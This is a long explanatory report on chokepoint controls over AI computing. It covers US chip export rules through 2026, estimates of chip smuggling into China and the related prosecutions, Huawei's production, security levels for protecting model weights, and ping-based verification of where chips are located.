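# Chokepoint controls on AI computing: chips, network links and the data that leaves data centres

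## What a chokepoint is and which ones AI computing has

A chokepoint in AI development is a place that the work has to pass through and that few parties control. Whoever controls it can see what goes through, or stop it. Advanced AI has several. A few firms make the specialised chips it runs on, very fast links join those chips into clusters inside data centres, and a comparatively small number of connections carry data out of the buildings. Governments already act on the supply of chips. In October 2022, for example, the United States stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recounts. Controls on the links and the outgoing connections are mostly proposals, with some early practice.

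### Watching and cutting off

The theory comes from political science. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) asked how a state can use an economic network to coerce others. They argued that such networks tend to grow lopsided, whereas many scholars had pictured globalisation as a web with so many paths that everyone depends on everyone else and nobody can dominate. A service is worth more to each user the more users it has, so newcomers join where others already have, and in time most of the traffic runs through a few hubs. SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions, carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries relied on it. Its founding banks wanted something faster and safer than telex and did not plan to build an instrument of sanctions.

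A state with authority over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through it, or it can shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect. A register of who owns AI chips is an example of the first, and a ban on selling them is an example of the second. A device on a data centre's outgoing cable could serve either purpose, so "chokepoint" in the broader sense means the place itself, however the state uses it.

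To use either power, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as suitable laws and agencies. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could read SWIFT's traffic and exclude banks from it when they agreed to do so. The US government could also make American companies hand over internet data, but no domestic institution had the power to cut other countries off from the internet. Similarly, a government may be able to ban exports of a chip but have no agency that could make sense of a data centre's traffic records.

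*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the condition as a bargaining advantage over others in "a contained system" that an actor gains from its position in a network. The advantage lasts only while the others cannot leave. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the cables that carried messages for international trade, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman exempt commodities that many suppliers sell, because a buyer can go elsewhere. AI chips fit the theory awkwardly because they are goods, not a messaging service. Buyers cannot leave mainly because the chips are so hard to make. The machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop, though a rival with enough money and time could repeat that work.

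### Chips, weights and the traffic between them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Training uses this arithmetic to set a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Inference uses the finished weights to produce answers one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of a word. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips for inference can run the model without the data, skill or money that went into training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the computing cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

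At each step of training, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and calculate how far and in which direction to shift each weight to reduce that error. This list of corrections is called the gradient. A large training run spreads the examples over thousands of chips, so each group of chips calculates only its share of the corrections. In the usual method, all the groups must combine their shares before any of them can start the next step. A gradient has one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, that is about two terabytes. An answer of a thousand tokens is a few kilobytes of text, several hundred million times smaller.

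A node is a server, or a tightly linked group of servers that works as one unit. The links within a node are the fastest. The network between nodes is slower, but its builders still design it to carry gradients. The connections that cross the boundary of the data centre are slower still, and in a building that does only inference they carry little besides questions and answers. Inference also needs less from the network between nodes than training does. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and separate copies don't need to exchange anything.

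The division of the world's AI computing among training, inference and research is uncertain. Sastry and colleagues cite 2021 estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of the workload. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes training as historically the larger expense, with inference and research now taking a growing share. Both may be right, because the estimates cover all kinds of AI service, while the Brookings description covers the infrastructure behind the most advanced models. Either way, a control that simply shut down large clusters would also shut down a great deal of ordinary service, and much of the design work on network controls aims to distinguish training from inference.

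### Why hardware and not data or ideas

A regulator who wanted to steer AI could in principle act on any of its inputs. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs on four properties and find that computing hardware scores highest on each.

| | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
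| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Hardware is detectable because it is big and hot. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, of a kind Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields. Hardware is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. A chip that works for one user cannot work for another at the same time, and its owner can always unplug it. Data and algorithms, once published, cost almost nothing to copy, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Hardware is easy to quantify because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and link bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. Supply is also concentrated.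 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020 and depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

The same paper acknowledges that detection has limits. A state could build a data centre underground, though at extra cost. Satellite photographs of a building do not show what its chips are calculating, and most large data centres hold mainly general-purpose machines.

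The low marks for trained models need a qualification too. Weights are easy to copy once they are out, but until then they are a file of perhaps several terabytes on a limited number of servers, and few employees need to read the whole of it. Ideas are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights are therefore easier to control than ideas but harder to control than hardware, and guarding them is worthwhile as long as few copies exist.

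The most serious objection to relying on hardware controls is that the amount of hardware needed keeps falling. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a training run that needs 64,000 chips today would need 1,000 in four years, even if the chips did not improve. Sastry and colleagues answer that the frontier moves too, so the most capable models of any given year will still need enormous clusters. That answer works if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else. But if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, controlling hardware only delays its spread. Specialised models are another gap in hardware controls. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about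 a hundredth of the computing that GPT-4 did.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of control over computing. Visibility means knowing who is developing what. For example, a US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Allocation means deciding who gets computing, whether by subsidising universities or by refusing exports. They call allocation a blunt tool, since a regulator has to know in advance which users will do harm. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule, or making the rule physically hard to break. A cloud company might withdraw service from an offender, chips might stop working when a digital licence expires, or a large training run might start only after several parties had approved it.

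Visibility is a form of the watching that Farrell and Newman describe, and the other two are forms of shutting out. In 2024 the authors described the hardware versions of enforcement as speculative, and they disagreed about which measures would be desirable. A remote off-switch would be an attractive target for hackers, and a repressive government could use a register of everyone's computing. The authors recommend leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone.

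### From the chip factory to the customer

The supply chain for a language model sold through an online service, for example, begins with an ASML machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. TSMC uses the machine to make chips that Nvidia designed. Export controls apply to both the machines and the finished chips, and a treaty could allow inspectors to visit the factory. The chips then travel through distributors to a data centre. Location verification, which estimates a chip's position from how fast it answers a signal, could be used to check whether the chips are where sales records indicate they should be.

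In the data centre, engineers join the nodes into a cluster and train the model for weeks or months. At this stage a verifier could impose an interconnect limit, which caps the data rate between nodes at a level that hinders large-scale training but permits inference. The verifier could also install network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on a link without interrupting it. The finished weights go into storage and onto the servers that run inference. An egress limit caps the data rate out of those systems, so that a thief would need a very long time to copy the weights out. When customers use the model, the company can check who they are and look for signs of distillation, in which a customer trains another model on the answers. Other customers rent the chips themselves, and the cloud provider is in the best position to question them.

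The earlier points on this route involve fewer parties and give cruder control, since nobody at the factory can tell what a given chip will be used for. The controls also differ in technological readiness. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives them preliminary grades. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. It finds no technological hurdle to tracking shipments or to monitoring and restricting computing at data centres. It puts the security of model weights in the middle. Location tracking and usage rules built into the chips get the lowest grade, which is reserved for ideas without even working prototypes. The grades cover only technology, so a measure graded as ready may still have no government behind it.

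### Keeping weights in and keeping training out

Controls on a data centre's networks aim to prevent the exfiltration (unauthorised removal) of model weights and to show that no forbidden training takes place. Barnett and colleagues list these aims under separate headings, and the difference between them affects nearly every design choice.

When the aim is to prevent the theft of model weights, the company that runs the data centre is the defender and wants the control to work. The relevant traffic crosses the boundary of the building or storage system, and a single successful theft can't be undone. When the aim is to rule out forbidden training, the company or state that runs the data centre is under suspicion. It becomes the prover, which must show an outside verifier that it follows the rule. The relevant traffic then runs mostly between nodes, and a large training run lasts long enough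 to give the verifier many chances to detect it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the first aim no longer applies to that model, but a limit on training new ones may still be worth having.

A control built for one aim can affect the other. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers and security specialists, proposes preventing theft of the most sensitive models' weights by keeping them in enclaves, each inside a single building with a physical cap on outgoing data. But gradients are as large as weights, so the same cap might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft lists this as an open problem.

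### How determined an actor

Sastry and colleagues warn that determined actors will often find a way round restrictions on computing. These actors range from an angry employee to an intelligence service. RAND grades attackers more precisely, by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed against one grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce RAND's figures.

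| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal group | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Company insider | Far fewer resources, but access from within | Not specified | SL3 |
| State, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
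| Leading state, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders and criminal groups share a level because defending against them takes similar resources, though the measures differ. A state can fall into either of the top two levels, depending on how badly it wants the particular model. RAND says a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most operations at that level, while for SL5 it need only be plausible that the system can.

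RAND's scale grades protection against the theft of weights, so it does not cover the smuggling of chips. A smuggling ring might still have as many people and as much money as the scale's criminal group, or resemble a stronger attacker if a state backs it. The scale also assumes that the defender controls the building. When a verifier suspects a state of forbidden training, the state owns the chips, employs the staff and can open any cabinet at night. A data centre at SL5 could therefore still be breaking a treaty.

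Companies still fall short of SL5, even for the purpose the scale was designed for. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, gives an outsider's estimate that the leading AI companies are at roughly SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, judges that current best practice falls short of SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from August 2026, contains a design for SL5 buildings that do only inference and use one-way data links. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and software that operators cannot readily change. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they start with facilities and hardware because these take years to plan and build.

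## Controlling who can make and buy advanced chips

Export controls apply at the start of a chip's route from factory to customer. Their effectiveness depends on where in the supply chain a government intervenes. Some supplies come from a single company, and losing them may affect a customer within weeks or only after years.

### From silicon wafer to AI chip

A chip factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, using light to project the pattern. The finest circuits need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light at 193 nanometres. A factory with only DUV machines can still make fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and adds errors, so fewer of the finished chips work. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine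 to China, so SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, makes its best chips with DUV machines.

TSMC and a few competitors turn wafers into processor dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. A wafer spends three to four months in the factory, so a customer that TSMC dropped would stop receiving dies after about that long. In 2020 a change in US rules forced TSMC to drop Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that also designs China's leading AI chips. Huawei used chips it had stockpiled for a while. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, though part of the fall came from selling one of its phone brands.

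A processor die is of little use for AI without very fast memory. To produce each token, an AI chip must read a large part of the model's weights from memory, and with ordinary memory it would spend most of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory solves this with stacks of memory dies right beside the processor. During packaging, a factory joins the stacks and the processor on a common base full of fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work too. In 2023 and 2024, a shortage of packaging capacity held back Nvidia's sales.

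| Step | Leading suppliers | What a refusal to supply would stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML: all EUV machines and most advanced DUV ones; Nikon and Canon of Japan sell the rest | New factories; without servicing, existing ones too | Years for machines, months for servicing |
| Fabrication | TSMC: about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and nearly all leading AI chips | Processor dies | Three to four months |
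| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix of South Korea: over half in 2025; Samsung and Micron most of the rest | Finished AI chips, however many dies the customer has | When stocks run out |
| Packaging | TSMC: most of it | Finished AI chips | Weeks |
| Chip design | Nvidia: well over half of the world's AI computing capacity; Google, Amazon and AMD most of the rest | New purchases | At once, but installed chips keep working |

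A ban on finished chips takes effect fastest, but the buyer keeps the chips it has already installed, which may stay useful for five years or more. A ban on lithography machines doesn't reduce this year's output, but the target can't make up for it by stockpiling chips, because each new generation of chips needs better machines than the last.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Most of these chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a server company in Asia may build them into machines for a customer in Asia. The United States claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines to etch, deposit or inspect the layers on a wafer, and most chip designers use American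 design software. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to send a controlled chip from Taiwan to China. This is the kind of legal jurisdiction over a hub that Farrell and Newman's theory requires.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and who gets one. It scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 15,832. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Some lower-scoring chips also need one if their performance is high for their silicon area, since a buyer could otherwise build a powerful system from many small chips.

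A published threshold lets a manufacturer know exactly what it may still sell. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier of controls began. The score leaves out memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. The H20 was poor for training but good for inference.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

The United States had restricted individual companies before, most prominently Huawei from 2019. In October 2022 it began to control whole classes of goods: the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The 2022 rule covered AI chips only if they exceeded limits on both processing speed and the data rate between chips, so Nvidia responded by selling China the same processors with slower links. The Commerce Department closed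 this loophole in October 2023. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on their own chipmaking machines that year, and in December 2024 the Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory to the US controls.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and in July it lifted the restriction. China then restricted H20 imports itself, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. A January 2026 rule then allowed BIS to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is under a set limit. The H200 qualifies with a score of about 15,800,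 but Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, which is too high.

Meanwhile, a change of policy had created doubt about what the law was. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and it also moved some older licence requirements to a different part of the regulations. After the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters began to ask whether the older requirements had lapsed too, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia bought advanced chips from American suppliers or regional distributors. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that any buyer with a parent company in China needs a licence, wherever the buyer is, and that this had been the law since November 2023. Officials continued to disagree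 about whether their policy had left a gap.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences. The rule also restricts sales to overseas data centres that Chinese companies could use for training.

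As of 9 December 2026, China can buy weaker chips without a US licence and H200-class chips with one. It cannot legally buy Blackwell chips, but the Commerce Department could reverse that decision on its own.

### The measures in the defence bill

Congress may take that decision away. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within the week. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips and ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling China more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

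Lawmakers favour defence bills for passing chip controls because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Such measures can still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got lawmakers to drop a similar one, the Gain AI Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the change of mood to a Senate hearing in early December, where senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. The attorney general has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

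The MATCH Act matters most for Chinese production, and it has met the most resistance from abroad. As drafted in the autumn, it would have barred ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML publicly opposes it and expects knock-on effects throughout the chip industry (Boero, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*, 2026). In July 2026, Beijing denounced the whole package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

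McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the December text was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced machines that China can still buy. This would apply the foreign direct product rule, this time to the Dutch and Japanese companies that make the machines, and their governments would have little say.

### How many chips get through

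*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who gives two reasons why smuggling is easy. The chips are made outside the United States, so American police have little chance to intercept them. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at several points along the way.

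The estimate is probably Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Many of these chips were newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its arithmetic speed. The median on that measure is 660,000.

Epoch AI calculated this number in two ways, one of which starts where chips leave the legal trade. The researchers added up the cases described in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted these for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived, then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The median estimate was about 530,000.

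The other calculation is based on sales by dealers in China, where selling smuggled chips is not a crime and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got a median of about 700,000. The method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied about 100,000 H100s in all, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

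The closeness of the two results is weaker confirmation than it looks, because each has a range spanning about a factor of ten, and the ranges would have overlapped even if one result were badly wrong. The documented total also rests mostly on two cases, named after the companies Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up nearly nine tenths of it. No court has yet tried either case.

Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and the world had about 22 million. The conversion of the estimate below uses these totals.

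| | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled by end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of AI computing in China | About a fifth | About a third | More than half |
| Share of AI computing in the world | 1% | 3% | 7% |

Smuggling thus adds a lot to China's AI computing but little to the world total. The median is about what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. Even with the smuggled chips, China held less than a tenth of the world's AI computing. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

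### The prosecutions of 2026

In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, announced the largest case so far, involving $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. Prosecutors say that two men affiliated with the company and an outside broker sold the servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment values the servers that reached China in April and May 2025 alone at $510 million. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Of the other two, one has pleaded not guilty and one is a fugitive. Super Micro says that the men broke its rules and that it is cooperating.

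On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the head of a Chinese electronics company. AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) describes the new indictment, which accuses him of working with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to pay for servers and ship them to China. This is the government's strongest allegation yet against Megaspeed. Press reports had already shown that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia has told Congress that it found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. If the two schemes handled some of the same servers, Epoch AI's April list of known cases counts those servers twice.

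The new indictment also suggests why ordinary checks failed. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had gone, and when Super Micro's compliance staff raised concerns, one defendant allegedly pressed them to hurry.

Most cases are far smaller. *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (MCAC, 2026), a notice from Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre, describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand. Feldgoise thinks enforcement cannot stop all smuggling and should aim to break up the large rings. The case list supports that aim, since two operations handled so much of the known volume. But the list may be misleading, because large operations are the most likely to get caught.

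### What China makes for itself

Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia GPUs entered China legally that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the stronger 910C in 2026, Bloomberg reported in September 2025. A 910C has about four fifths of the H100's speed on paper, so the planned output equals about 480,000 H100s. That is less computing power than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and about 2 per cent of the world's stock at that date. Huawei does not publish delivery figures, and these numbers exclude the smaller amounts added by other Chinese designers.

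Some of Huawei's earlier chips used foreign-made dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 forecast by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Huawei relied in 2024 and 2025 on a stockpile of dies made by TSMC, which it had obtained through an intermediary. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months, and SMIC to have the capacity to take over by then. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, and SMIC's advanced lines could handle 45,000 on a conservative estimate.

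If that forecast was right, memory is now the tighter limit. Since December 2024, export controls have barred Chinese companies from buying high-bandwidth memory, except inside finished chips such as the H20. CXMT, China's main maker of working memory for computers, was still some years behind SK Hynix in 2025. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its 2026 chips would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design. Relying on DUV lithography also handicaps SMIC, which gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and the gap widens as circuits shrink.

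### Do the controls slow China down?

People who favour the controls point first to China's shortage of advanced chips. McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia, and estimates its total output of AI computing at a few per cent of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that buyers cannot easily find substitutes. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

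Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia, say that they give Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Opponents argue that revenue that once funded American research now funds Chinese research, and that Chinese engineers are learning to write software for Huawei's chips. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) describes how Huawei moved into chipmaking and became the domestic alternative to Nvidia despite years of US restrictions. Reuters also reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine for making advanced chips. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for those.

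It's hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. When the US allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted them, so its drive for self-reliance evidently does not depend on an American ban.

The disagreement is about what limits Chinese output. If Huawei lacked customers, a ban on Nvidia's chips would help it by sending buyers to Huawei. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, extra Nvidia chips add to China's computing without reducing Huawei's sales. The evidence for 2024 and 2025 fits the second case better. Huawei relied on foreign dies, memory was scarce and smuggled chips sold at a premium. Over ten years, it becomes more plausible that a ban would help Huawei, because a guaranteed market makes it worthwhile to invest in machines and memory. The controls on equipment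 keep that investment from paying off quickly. They do more to preserve the American lead than the ban on chips does, and the ban would be much weaker without them.

### Rare earths and other ways to hit back

China has chokepoints of its own. It mines about 60 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines about 90 per cent. Manufacturers need them for the strong magnets in electric motors, hard drives and precision machinery, including the machines in chip factories. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Some carmakers had to halt production lines within weeks.

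In October 2025 China went further and copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. Its new rules would have required a Chinese licence for such goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. Three weeks later the two countries' presidents met in South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept its April licences in place. In return, the United States suspended for the same period a recent rule that had extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

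Countries can also use cheap chips as a chokepoint. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then stopped exports from the company's packaging plant in Guangdong. Nexperia's chips cost a few cents each, but cars need hundreds of them, and European carmakers soon warned of production stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

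Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, and the United States, Australia and Japan are paying for new mines and refineries. These will take years to replace Chinese supply, especially of the heavier metals. Until then, any American government that wants to tighten chip controls has to consider what China could withhold in return.

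## Checking where chips are and locking them remotely

An American export licence names a buyer and a destination. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up once they have shipped. BIS can send inspectors, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says its resources are extremely constrained. Inspectors may also be deceived. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly had dummy servers ready for them to count.

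Engineers have proposed using the chips themselves for some of this work. Chips could respond to signals that reveal roughly where they are, and recent models would need little more than software to do this. Chips could also stop working unless someone renews their permission to run, though most designs for this require new hardware.

### How a signal shows where a chip is

Ping-based location verification needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, and a secret key stored inside the chip. The landmark sends the chip a new random number each time, so that nobody can record an old answer and reuse it. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. The landmark times the reply and checks the signature against a public key on file, which shows that this particular chip answered.

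Signals have a maximum speed, so the reply time puts an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel 1.5 times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

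An owner can delay a chip's replies but cannot speed them up. Delay could make a chip in Malaysia seem to be in China, but a chip in China cannot reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Smugglers need to make a distant chip look near, which added delay cannot do. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Added delay enlarges the circles, so an owner who interferes with the timing produces a suspiciously large search area rather than a false location.

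Cable detours, routers and the time the chip needs to sign also delay the reply. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* assumes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre in its worked example, six times the minimum for fibre. At that rate, a chip has to be within 100 km of the landmark to reply in 6 milliseconds, but a 6-millisecond reply only proves that it is within 600 km. The verifier therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centres, and these servers may be hardest to set up where smuggling is common.

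Even under good conditions, the method locates a chip only to within about 20 miles, according to CSET figures reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not whether it has moved from an approved company to an unapproved one across town.

GPS is much more precise, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours signal delay because it is harder to fake. The paper estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, which can already prove their identity to a remote computer.

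### What CSET's comparison found

The most thorough assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation (GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to). They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

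To compare inspections with pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up the leads. They call the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial", which is less encouraging than the 2024 estimate. Feldgoise also expects the checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but says nobody can know how much.

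Few smugglers would let a diverted chip keep responding to location checks from China, so a more likely warning sign is a chip that stops responding. Chips also stop responding when they break, sit in storage or run in a data centre with no outside connection, and investigators would have to sort through these cases. Even so, a list of unresponsive chips would give BIS more information than it has now, particularly if hundreds of chips sold to one customer stopped responding in the same month.

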